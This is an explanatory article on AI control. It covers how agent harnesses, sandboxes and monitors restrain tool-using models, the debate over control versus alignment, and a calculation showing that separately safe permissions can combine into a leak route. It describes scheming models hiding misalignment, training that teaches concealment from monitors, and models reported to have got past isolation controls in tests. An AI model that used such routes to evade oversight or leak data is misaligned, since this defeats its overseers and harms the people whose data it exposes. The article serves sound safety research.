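# Tool access and AI control evaluations: can tools let an AI system get around its safety measures?

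## How an AI system uses tools, and what restrains it

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Many systems that companies now build around these models also use tools to search the web, run programs, edit files, send messages and make payments. A tool is a function that runs outside the model at the model's request. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing towards a goal.

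Tools make agents useful, but they also make bad choices more harmful, since an agent with tools can change files, accounts and other computers without a person performing the step. AI control researchers study whether the safety measures around a model would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tried to defeat them, and control evaluations test this. Some tools may give a model ways around those measures. Judging whether they do requires knowing what happens when a model uses a tool and which parts of the process restrain it.

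### One tool call, step by step

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a language model on its own cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session. These abilities come from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that receives its tool requests, checks them, carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. The term "harness" has no settled definition yet, and some writers call part or all of this software a "scaffold".

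In a hypothetical office, a maintenance agent looks after the staff's computers. Its three tools let it read support tickets, install software packages from an approved list, and send email. A ticket arrives reporting that the PDF reader on the front-desk computer no longer opens.

Before the model produces anything, the harness places a description of each tool in the model's input. The description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does and when to use it, and the details that a request must contain. For the installation tool, these might be the names of the package and the computer. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that the descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions before the conversation, and count toward the limit on how much text the model can take in. The model receives only this description. Anthropic's *How tool use works*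 explains that Claude models never receive the code behind a tool, so if a tool does more than its description mentions, the model can find this out only from the results.

The model then writes a request. This is text like the rest of its output, but in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, so that the harness can tell it apart from ordinary prose. Here the first request is to read the ticket. A response can contain several requests or none. OpenAI offers a strict setting that guarantees the details match the format the developer specified, but a request to install the wrong program can still match that format.

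Next the harness checks that the requested tool exists and that the agent's permissions cover this use of it. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error if the model names a function that the developer never defined. If the request passes, the harness runs the tool's code. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's guide, and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* likewise leaves execution to the developer's application. For some tools, such as web search, the company that provides the model can run the code on its own servers. The model still only makes the request, but the provider, rather than the developer, is then in a position to check it before the tool runs.

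The result usually comes back as text, though some systems can also return images or files. The harness adds it to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which writes its next request based on the ticket's contents. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer that contains no request or the harness reaches a limit on time or the number of rounds.

### What an effect depends on

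Every change the maintenance agent makes to a computer therefore depends on software and permissions that somebody supplied. A permission is anything the harness, an account or a credential allows the agent to do. The installation tool works because a developer wrote it, an administrator gave it an account on the staff's computers, and the office network lets it connect to them. If any of these is missing, the tool can't install anything, even if the model writes a flawless request.

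Four terms from computing describe how people supply or withhold such things:

- An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request something from another. The email tool sends a message by calling the email provider's API.
- A credential is a password, key or token that shows a service who is asking, and the service decides on that basis what to allow.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The ones that OpenAI uses in training and testing are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, as the company explains in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
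- Network access is the ability to connect to other computers. An administrator can open it fully, limit it to certain addresses or switch it off.

How much each of these matters depends on how broad the tools are. The maintenance agent has three narrow tools, and a reader can tell roughly what it can do from the list. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, provides a set of tools for evaluating models. Its reference for them, *inspect_ai.tool*, includes much broader tools, such as a shell, which executes whatever commands the computer accepts. The list of tools reveals very little about what an agent with a shell can do. The sandbox, credentials and network settings impose most of the limits on such an agent, and the institute's shell and Python tools do run inside a sandbox.

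*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that a model with no tools can still affect the world through people who act on what it writes. In that case, though, the text has an effect only if a person acts on it.

### A request that goes through and a request that stops

In the front desk example, the model has read the ticket and now asks to install a PDF reader. The harness finds the package on the approved list, runs the installer with the credential the office set aside for it, and returns a line of text reporting success. The model then requests an email to the colleague who filed the ticket. The harness checks that the address belongs to the office and passes the message to the email service. The loop ends when the model writes a short closing note that contains no request.

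A second ticket is for a video editor that is not on the list. The model writes an installation request in the same form as before. The harness compares the name with the list, finds no match and runs nothing. It still returns a message that the office has not approved the package.

That line becomes part of the model's next input, and the run continues. A sensible next step would be an email suggesting that the colleague ask a manager for approval. The model might also repeat the request or look for another way to get the program onto the computer. The refusal stopped only one action. The agent still has its goal and its other tools, and it can now use the information that this attempt was refused when choosing what to do next.

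The office could also have the harness hold certain requests until a person has reviewed them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval*, a reviewer using the institute's software can approve the request, reject it or end the run. OpenAI recommends in its guidance on approvals that ambiguous or high-risk actions be paused before the tool runs. It adds that the system should "fail closed", meaning that the action does not happen if the reviewer does not answer in time.

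### Three kinds of safety measure

Agent developers rely on restrictions, monitoring, and behaviour trained into the model. These three safeguards act at different points in the loop.

Trained behaviour takes effect when the model writes its request. Suppose a ticket tells the maintenance agent to email the staff's home addresses to an outside company. A well-trained model declines, so the harness has nothing to block. Training can therefore cover situations nobody thought to write a rule for, but the trained behaviour also has to last through long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model whose good behaviour lasted longer.

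Written instructions also belong in this category, although they look like restrictions. If the office tells the agent in writing to install only approved packages, but the harness has no list to check against, the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes standing instructions, which are text the model reads, from mandatory checks, which have to sit outside the model's discretion.

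Restrictions are technical limits outside the model on what its actions can reach or change. Most apply when the harness checks a request or when the tool runs. These are the approved list, the sandbox, the network settings and the email provider's check of the credential. The bluntest restriction comes earlier, when the developer leaves out a tool altogether. Restrictions do not depend on the model's reasons for making a request, so they are especially useful when those reasons are in doubt.

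Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxes and permission rules as separate components because they can fail in different ways. The sandbox sets the outer boundary, and the permission rules determine what the agent may do inside it without asking. An agent can delete the wrong files even when the sandbox works perfectly, and a careful approval rule doesn't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "security layer" alone which of these failures an agent is exposed to.

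Monitoring means that people, software or other models review a model's actions or written reasoning. It can happen before a tool runs, between rounds of the loop, or after the run ends. Human approval combines monitoring with restriction, because a person reviews the action and the harness enforces their decision. Monitoring after a run cannot recall a sent email, but it can catch problems that checks on single requests miss. OpenAI says systems usually block disallowed actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. It argues that this is no longer enough when an agent works for hours or days, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved.

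OpenAI had reached this view after it paused internal use of a long-running model because of unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not captured. It then added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases from failures it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch unfamiliar ones.

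A monitor also has to check the outcome of an agent's actions, since the agent's own report may be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. Whether it succeeded depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, the maintenance agent's email about the PDF reader doesn't prove that the front-desk computer has one.

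### Why the whole system is the thing to assess

What a model can do and what it tends to do both change with the software around it, so results from testing it in one product may not apply in another. Its core capabilities and the effects of its training do carry over to every product.

Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons of the same model's capability in different harnesses. In the most striking, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile-app programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. There were only 50 tasks, so this is one success against six, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. A better-controlled test changed only the harness, and the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

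There is less evidence on how a harness affects safety, but the difference is much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during cybersecurity tests that ran without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure in such tests, and found that this propensity can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system message. Gertler and colleagues caution that the figure is preliminary, comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, so it doesn't show how much harnesses matter in general. Even if the true reduction were far smaller, testing the model in one setting would be a poor guide to how it behaves in the other.

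Anthropic warns that others can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the right thing to assess is often the complete deployed system, meaning the model, its controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and environment.

Each item on that list matters for the maintenance agent. A mistaken request does little damage if the agent's credential works only for approved packages, but the same request could alter any computer in the building if the agent has an administrator's password. If the harness keeps notes between runs, an error in one run can affect what the agent does in later ones. The agent's surroundings also matter, because anyone who can file a ticket can put text in front of the model, and anyone who receives its email may act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki make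 a similar point about an agent that can read a database but not write to it. The agent can't change the database directly, but it could still cause harm if its output goes to people or to other systems with wider permissions. An assessor has to trace these channels through the whole system, including any permissions that matter only in combination.

The arrangement also changes over time. Developers revise harnesses between releases, users alter settings between runs, and some agents can edit their own tools and configuration mid-run. Gertler and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record which model ran in which harness, and what changed along the way. If the office gives its maintenance agent a fourth tool, the old test results are for a system the office no longer runs, even though the model is the same.

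## Control and alignment as two grounds for trusting a system

An office that lets its maintenance agent run unattended could defend the decision in two ways. It could argue that the model reliably acts as the office intends, which is a claim about alignment. Or it could argue that the harness, the credentials and the monitoring would prevent serious harm whatever the model tried, which is a claim about control.

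Alignment is the degree to which a model's own dispositions lead it to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tried yet. A good record is evidence of alignment, but a model can also have one because nothing has tested it.

Because users can have bad intentions, *A Three-Facet Framework for AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes a model that tries to do what its user wants from one that refuses to do what most people consider morally unacceptable. A model that obeys a dishonest manager fits only the first description. The two descriptions overlap more if developers' intentions also count, because developers usually want their models to refuse such a manager.

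Control is the property of a deployed system that its safety measures prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tries to defeat them. The idea in this form comes from Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), in which Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies should make sure of this property for their powerful models. A control claim has to specify the system, including its tools and permissions, and the outcomes that count as unacceptable. It also leaves room for a small remaining risk. Let S be all the strategies that the model is able to find and carry out in that system, let P(U | s) be the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it follows strategy s, and let ε be the largest risk the operator will accept. Control then requires that

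P(U | s) ≤ ε for every s in S.

Nothing in this condition depends on which strategy the model would choose. An alignment claim is about exactly that choice.

### The maintenance agent in four situations

Suppose some support tickets contain home addresses, because staff ask for equipment to be delivered there. The one outcome the office considers unacceptable is an outsider obtaining those addresses. In the controlled version of the system, the harness sends email only to colleagues, and there is no other way to get information out of the office. In the uncontrolled version, the email tool accepts any recipient, and the rule against writing to outsiders appears only in the model's instructions.

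| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The model does not try to send the addresses out. If a misleading ticket tricks it into trying, the harness rejects the email. | The model does not try to send the addresses out. If a misleading ticket tricks it into trying, the email goes. |
| **Misaligned** | The model tries to send the addresses out, and the harness rejects the email. | The model sends the addresses out. |

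*Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* (2023), a forum post, includes a similar table. The post describes a hypothetical aligned AI with no monitor or off switch. Its author thought people might flourish under it but would be nervous about a rare, serious mistake.

An office that checks only for leaked addresses can't tell most of these situations apart. A month without a leak could mean that the model is aligned, that the email check works, or that a misaligned model has not yet had an occasion to act. The harness's log is more informative, because a rejected email to an outsider gives the office a reason to investigate the model. Redwood Research counts such a catch as a success, because it wants developers to catch a model working against them before it causes a catastrophe.

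A misaligned agent under control can still do its job badly. It might close tickets without fixing anything, and the control claim would remain true, because shoddy repairs are not on the office's list of unacceptable outcomes.

The addresses might also stay in the office because the model is too weak to get them out. A misaligned model with unrestricted email leaks nothing if it can't find the addresses in a long ticket history or write a valid request. Redwood Research relied on this ground in 2024, when it judged GPT-4 incapable of plotting against its developers. It knew no other way to rule out such plotting with confidence. It also described tests for dangerous capabilities as a special case of control evaluation, in which evaluators imagine that the developer has no safeguards. Relying on weakness is convenient because nobody has to understand the model's dispositions or build a restriction,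 but it stops working once a stronger model, a better harness or a new tool provides the missing capability.

### Motives and options

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He divided methods for keeping such AI safe into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

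Bostrom listed four kinds of capability control. Boxing places the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm", as a sandbox is meant to do. Tripwires, a form of monitoring, detect attempted transgressions and react to them. Stunting makes the system safe by limiting its internal abilities. Incentive methods arrange the system's environment so that it has reasons to behave well whatever its final goals are. Bostrom's term "control problem" can mislead present-day readers because it also covers motivation selection. He saw much of what researchers now call alignment as a way of solving the control problem.

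Bostrom thought that people would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI became superintelligent. John Danaher's 2014 account for IEET, a technology ethics institute, explains that a superintelligent AI might have such an advantage over humanity that nobody could constrain it. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence.

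Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, makes motives less central to his definition of success. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely draw on those agents' main beneficial abilities, gain the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid losing control to AI along the way. He deliberately leaves open how much the agents' motives must contribute to this. In an earlier version of the essay, he says more explicitly that people could solve the problem by only ever controlling their superintelligences and getting the work they wanted from them, even if those systems did not share human values.

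Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes shaping an AI's motives from shaping its options. On his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best non-rogue option. The relevant motives are how much it wants power and how much it dislikes both the means of getting it and the consequences of failing. Its options depend on its capabilities and environment. Developers can remove rogue options, make them less likely to succeed, or make cooperation more attractive.

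In Carlsmith's scheme, tools are part of the environment, along with credentials and network connections. The scheme also helps show how strict a control claim is. A model with bad motives and a harmful option might still hold back because the attempt could fail. The office may benefit from that restraint, but it can't count it as control, because a control claim assumes that the model does try.

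### Can anyone verify alignment?

Proponents of control argue that nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned, and that companies will deploy models anyway. They say developers can still test their safety measures on the assumption that the model is working against them, and therefore should. Critics have challenged every step of this argument.

Redwood Research wrote in 2024 that existing techniques could not establish whether a model was scheming, that is, seeking power while hiding its misalignment. A scheming model would have a reason to produce any good behaviour a tester observes. Redwood allowed that a technical breakthrough might make it possible to tell whether a model is scheming.

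One could object that verification is too high a standard. The office gives its human technician the keys without verifying their loyalty, relying on references and a good record, and a developer can observe far more of a model's behaviour than an employer sees of an applicant's. Redwood replies that companies serious about computer security assume some of their employees are compromised, because it is too hard to ensure that none are, and limit what any one employee could do.

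A model's past behavior is also only useful evidence if the old setting resembles the new one. That assumption is shaky, since OpenAI's own models behaved differently in another harness and in long runs. This suggests that a developer can misjudge how its own model will behave, even with full access to it. The differences aren't evidence of scheming, but the risk of misjudgment is enough to justify control.

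### Will companies deploy models anyway?

A critic can accept that nobody can verify alignment and conclude that companies shouldn't deploy the models. On this view, the argument for control treats deployment as inevitable when it is a company's decision, and a promise of control makes it easier for companies to deploy models they shouldn't.

Readers of John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) raised two worries about control. The first was that companies would use controlled AI to speed up the development of stronger AI at least as much as safety research, so safety would not catch up unless development paused. The second was that control might prevent the small disasters that would have alarmed people into acting, and then fail against a more capable system. In the same discussion, a defender of control replied that the first worry would be an objection to almost anything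 that gives developers more options. Redwood's proposals include holding off on building AI that is too capable to control.

The premise seems right as a prediction. OpenAI, for example, responded to its long-running model's unwanted behaviour by adding safeguards. The worry about lost alarms is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how much a near miss would change people's minds. Redwood expects that catching a model misbehaving would make a shutdown far more likely, but that depends on the company recognising the misbehaviour and telling others.

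### Can tests assume the worst?

In a control evaluation, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) looks for strategies the model could use to cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then tries to train the model to carry out these strategies, and the evaluators estimate how likely such an outcome would be. This measures what the model can do, which is easier to test than its goals. The red team also has more time than the model would, and it can try again after failing, whereas a deployed model that fails may be caught.

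Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, doubts that control can support much confidence in a system. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* (2025), he gives two reasons a company might want control. It could be an extra safeguard in case a model is less aligned than its developers think, or it could let the company use a model it knows is not aligned enough. He finds the first reason compelling but thinks the case for the second is hard to make.

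Leike sees a difficulty with elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators can't easily tell whether the red team has considered every strategy, or whether the model performed as well as it could. This is even harder to judge on tasks without a clear score, such as sabotaging research. If the evaluators underestimate the model, the safety measures may add very little. Leike grants that the red team only has to estimate the model's ability, and that it is often easy to check whether a model got past a safety measure.

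A reader of Leike's essay suggested giving the model more help in the test than it would have in deployment. Leike was not persuaded, because the extra help might strengthen the model in some respects but still leave it weaker than a real adversary in others.

Redwood Research concedes much of this. If an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, it says, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may be flawed. The difference matters once it goes into a calculation:

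P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(safety measures fail | scheming).

If, for illustration, the chance of scheming is 10%, the evaluation taken at face value implies an overall risk below 0.1%. After Redwood's correction, the risk is between 0.5% and 2%. Control still removes most of the danger in this example, so it is well worth having as a second safeguard. But a company that already believed its model was scheming would face a 5% to 20% risk of catastrophe, which few people would accept. This example supports Leike's distinction between his two reasons.

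Perrier (2025) objects in *Out of Control* that tests of AI safety measures supply evidence only for the conditions tested. Engineers derive guarantees using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and Perrier wants AI researchers to adopt their methods. For systems as unpredictable as language models, these methods would often yield probabilistic bounds instead of certainty. They also require a mathematical description of the system, which is much harder to write for an AI agent with shell access than for a motor.

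### Much stronger systems

Even a well-run evaluation might fail for a model far more capable than the people testing it. Carlsmith calls the central problem "superhuman strategies", which are ways of seeking power that people could not think of in advance or could not recognise while the AI was pursuing them. People can't test such strategies in a red-team exercise or design a monitor to flag them. This is why many alignment researchers have traditionally been sceptical of boxing. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction that a boxed superintelligence will get out "sooner or later".

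Redwood Research agrees that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful AI, because control depends on a fairly small gap in ability between the most capable models and the people and weaker models that oversee them. Redwood expects that before this gap becomes too large, there will be a period when companies have AI that is dangerous without safeguards but can still be controlled, and is useful enough to speed up safety research greatly. If companies develop AI as fast as possible, Redwood thinks this period could well be too short, perhaps six months or a year.

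Carlsmith similarly thinks that restricting an AI's options is most promising before AI systems become superintelligent, and that by then people will probably need a mature science of shaping AI motives. Restrictions could still have some value at that point, because an AI has less reason to attempt something that is likely to fail.

The objection therefore limits how long developers can rely on control, and both sides largely accept that limit. Neither can say when a particular system will reach it. Redwood identified hacking as one of the few areas in which vastly superhuman ability would be a serious problem for control. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, developers can't assume that a sandbox will hold merely because the model inside it isn't superintelligent.

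### Training that teaches concealment

Redwood presents alignment and control as two lines of defence, so a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. This is most reassuring if the two fail for unrelated reasons, but training can make their failures related.

Suppose a developer retrains a model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, and the flags become rarer. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the tendency to misbehave or has learned what the monitor detects. Redwood Research says that correcting a scheming model's mistakes in training could change its goals, its skill at avoiding mistakes in training, its general caution, or some mixture of these.

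If the training taught the model to conceal scheming, P(safety measures fail | scheming) has gone up, because the monitor tends to miss the scheming that remains. A failure rate measured before the training would be too low. Meanwhile, the developer may have become more confident that the model is aligned.

Control evaluations partly address this problem because they do not treat a model's good behaviour as evidence of good intentions, and they count skill at concealment as another capability for the red team to elicit. Redwood wants the evaluation to cover the plan for training as well as deployment. But this approach works only if the evaluators test the model produced by that training and succeed in eliciting the concealment, which raises Leike's difficulty again. A developer who uses the same monitor to train a model and to watch it does not have two fully independent safeguards.

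### Is control worth the effort?

Leike would rather researchers solve alignment than rely on control, and he calls alignment the more holistic and sustainable solution. He advises them to build something people can trust rather than "imprison a monster". He also argued in early 2025 that control added little because models did not yet pose much risk from misalignment.

Wentworth argues that control is aimed at the wrong danger. He accepts that an early, roughly human-level AI has perhaps a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but he thinks most of the risk comes later, from superintelligence. He expects companies to ask early AI how to align its successors and to get "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Researchers will struggle to spot the errors, and a company will build a superintelligence on a false solution without any AI having schemed.

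Shlegeris replied that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of the effort. He was unconvinced that the share should be below, say, 20%. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

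A commenter in the discussion used invented numbers to compare funding control with funding alignment. In the example, early AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk, so humanity has a 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, chance of surviving both. A billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5% and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%. The same money spent on alignment lowers the later risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding, but alignment gains 18 times as much in this example, which fits Wentworth's ranking better than the commenter's conclusion suggests. The ratio depends on the assumed risks. If the later risk were 50%, and the alignment money again roughly doubled the odds of surviving it, alignment would gain about six times as much.

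Other researchers have guessed at how to divide people between control and alignment work. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, favored a nearly even split among his readers. A commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* preferred three or four times as many people on alignment as on control.

These disagreements matter more to someone choosing a research career than to someone deciding what an agent may do. Most organisations that deploy agents can do something about control but little about alignment. The office with the maintenance agent, for example, did not train the model and has little hope of improving its dispositions, but it can restrict the email tool right away.

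There is also a moral objection to control. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay feared that extracting work from large numbers of misaligned AIs under surveillance could be a moral horror. A defender replied that the techniques seem harmless unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. Carlsmith thinks that if AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, nearly every technique he discusses is ethically troubling. Those techniques include shaping an AI's motives, so the objection does not obviously favour alignment over control.

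### Control as ordinary safety engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support control without assuming that the model is scheming. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the debate has focused too much on a few narrow approaches. One is model alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it operates. At the opposite extreme, a person reviews every decision, which removes much of the benefit of automation. The reviewer then starts approving decisions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor wins.

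They find more promise in methods that engineers already use. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set threshold, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. The principle of least privilege gives each user or program access only to what its task requires, such as by issuing a credential that works only for approved packages. Designers can also make actions reversible, for instance by letting the office undo any installation.

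Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they predict that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Someone who rejects that prediction can still adopt least privilege. They also expect the market to encourage control, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. This argument is more convincing for frequent errors than for rare disasters, which a company may never have experienced when it decides how much to spend on control.

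Their position and Redwood's differ mainly in what the safety measures have to withstand. A fail-safe designed for random faults may not hold against a model that searches for the one case it does not cover. Both positions borrow from security engineers, who have long planned for intelligent opponents. In practice, both sides would give the office similar advice about the agent's permissions, but Redwood would also have someone play a hostile agent and try to leak an address.

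### What a new tool does to each claim

Suppose the office adds a file-sharing tool so that the agent can send installation guides to staff, and the tool can create links that anyone can open. Adding the tool doesn't change the model or its training, but it makes the control claim false. That claim depended on the email check covering the only way to send information out of the office, and the agent now has another. Under the definition, S has gained a strategy with a high probability of an unacceptable outcome, even if the agent never uses that strategy.

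The tool affects the alignment claim less directly. Testers gathered the evidence for that claim without the tool, and experiments suggest that tools can change how a model behaves. The model's dispositions must also prevent more than before. As Carlsmith notes in an earlier essay, changes in an AI's surroundings change the standard its motives have to meet. When the harness blocked every email to an outsider, the office could tolerate a model that was a little careless with personal details. With public links available, the same carelessness could expose someone's address.

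Redwood Research compares control to company security, where a team repeats its analysis whenever the company launches a service or trains a new model. A new tool also requires a new analysis. Fixing a problem with the tool can be quick, since the administrator may only need to limit links to staff accounts or switch the tool off. Changing a model's dispositions takes longer, because a developer would have to retrain the model and then collect fresh evidence about it. However, switching the tool off may come too late if the agent has already created a link that still works.

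## The argument that a new tool can open a new route

People who worry about tools and control often have in mind cases like the office's, where a file-sharing tool that looks harmless on its own gives an agent a route to an outcome that the safety measures exist to prevent. Whether a tool does this depends on what else the agent can do, so making the argument requires a way to describe an agent's opportunities and how they combine.

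### What a leak requires

An affordance is an opportunity to act that a model has because of its surroundings, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection. Capability is what the model can do when it tries and has the means. Propensity is how likely the model is to take a given kind of action when it can.

The maintenance agent could expose a colleague's home address by creating a public link to a ticket that contains it. The model must be capable of finding the ticket and writing a valid request. It also needs the affordance, which here is the file-sharing tool and an account that can open the ticket. Finally, it must actually make the request, perhaps through carelessness, because of misleading instructions in a ticket, or on purpose. If any of these conditions is missing, the address isn't exposed. For example, a model that always removes personal details before sharing a file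 could create the link without revealing the address.

The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, James J. Gibson says he made up the noun for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". What it offers depends on the animal. A surface at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child, and a person can grasp a five-inch cube with one hand but not a ten-inch one. Two of Gibson's examples are close to the subject of AI tools. A chimpanzee behind bars can use a stick to pull in a banana it could not reach otherwise, and a wall stops a walker unless it has a door.

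*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the term central to a proposal for auditing AI. It uses "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment gives it. The paper distinguishes everything a system could do given any affordances at all from what it can do now with the ones it has. A trained chatbot that is stored but not running is still capable of conversation in the first sense, but it can't talk to anyone until somebody loads it.

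They placed "reachable capabilities" between these. This category also includes whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. In their example, a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it can find a calculator, so the addition is within its reach.

This usage differs from Gibson's. For him, an affordance depended on both the animal and its environment, while Sharkey and colleagues treat affordances and underlying capabilities as separate quantities that can each increase alone. This separation is useful to auditors because a developer trains the model and an administrator grants the tools. But Gibson's point about the child and the seat still applies. A model that programs well can do more with a shell than one that programs badly, so an office that installs a stronger model changes what its existing tools make possible, even if it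 leaves every permission the same.

Sharkey and colleagues also explain why some of the three parts are easier for an auditor to establish than others. One successful attempt in any setting shows that a system has a dangerous capability. To establish its propensities, the auditor needs a representative sample of the settings it might encounter, which is much harder to get. Affordances seem easiest to establish because the auditor can read the list of tools, but the list doesn't show what the system could reach through those tools. One of their main recommendations is to audit any proposed change to a system's affordances. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* accordingly treats affordances as one of the points where auditors can act.

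### How to calculate reach

Reach is everything an agent could affect from its starting permissions, including through what its own actions make available. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, provides a way to calculate it. Let A be the set of permissions the agent starts with. A rule X → y means that an agent with everything in the set X can obtain or bring about y. The calculation proceeds in rounds:

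C₀ = A

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ plus every y for which some rule X → y has all of X in Cₙ

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing, and the final set is reach(A). It always stops because there are finitely many things to add. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the rules, so a computer can handle large systems.

For example, the office might set up a second maintenance agent that can read tickets and install approved packages. It has no email or file-sharing tool, and nothing in its permissions looks like a way to send information out, but one of the approved packages publishes text on a public web page.

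| Round | What the calculation adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read tickets, install approved packages | The office granted both |
| 1 | Publish text on the web | An approved package does this once the agent installs it |
| 2 | Reveal home addresses to outsiders | The agent can read addresses in tickets and publish text |
| 3 | Nothing | No further rule applies |

An administrator who checked only the starting permissions would have missed the leak. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a similar, realistic case. A programming agent works inside a sandbox but is allowed to start the company's automated pipeline for building and releasing software. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox with credentials for live systems, so the agent can use it to do much of what the pipeline can do, even though the sandbox is working as designed.

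If reach(A) contains no unacceptable outcome, no strategy available to the model leads to one, so the system is under control however badly the model behaves. Control may still hold if reach(A) does contain one, because monitoring might catch the attempt or the model might be too weak to find the route. The calculation assumes that the model would find and take every route, whatever its actual skill or willingness.

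The calculation is less conservative about the rules themselves, because its results are only as reliable as the list of rules it uses. If the list omits the fact that the approved package publishes text, the calculation will wrongly classify the second maintenance agent as safe.

### Two permissions that are safe apart

The smallest example of a dangerous combination has two permissions. One lets an agent read private staff records (r), and the other lets it send messages outside the office (m). The outcome to avoid is that an outsider learns something from the records (d), and it requires both permissions, so the rule is {r, m} → d. Then

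reach({r}) = {r}

reach({m}) = {m}

reach({r, m}) = {r, m, d}.

An agent needs both permissions to leak the private addresses to an outsider, because the first gives it the addresses and the second lets it write to suppliers. Two administrators could each carefully review and approve one of these permissions without making a mistake about that permission.

Spera uses an example with this structure to prove that safety is not compositional, meaning that two safe sets of permissions can combine into an unsafe one. The proof is short, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera's contribution is to state the result for AI agents and work out what it implies for checking them.

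The proof depends on an outcome that needs both permissions at once. If each outcome needed only one permission, a combined set would reach only what its members reach separately, and approving permissions one at a time would be sound. Outcomes that need several things at once are common. In Spera's illustration, a travel agent that starts with a customer's request and profile gains ten more abilities over five rounds. The last is a discounted package, which it can offer only once it has the flight, hotel and insurance. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents with multiple tools, and 42.6% contained at least one step with several joint requirements. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows how often tools work in combination but is little evidence of how often the combination is dangerous.

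### How many combinations there are

Ten tools can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 triples. Including larger groups, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more tools, and approving each tool separately leaves all of them unexamined. An eleventh tool, however simple, adds another 10 pairs and 45 triples.

Under Spera's rules, adding a permission never reduces what an agent can reach. If an agent with all ten tools can reach nothing unacceptable, neither can an agent with fewer of them, so one calculation for the full set covers all 1,013 combinations. If the full set is unsafe, the office can find a cause by removing tools one at a time, repeating the calculation after each removal, and putting a tool back only if the set has become safe without it. The remaining tools form an unsafe combination that would become safe if any one of them were removed. There may be other such combinations,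 and listing them all can take very long in a large system because their number can grow exponentially with the number of tools.

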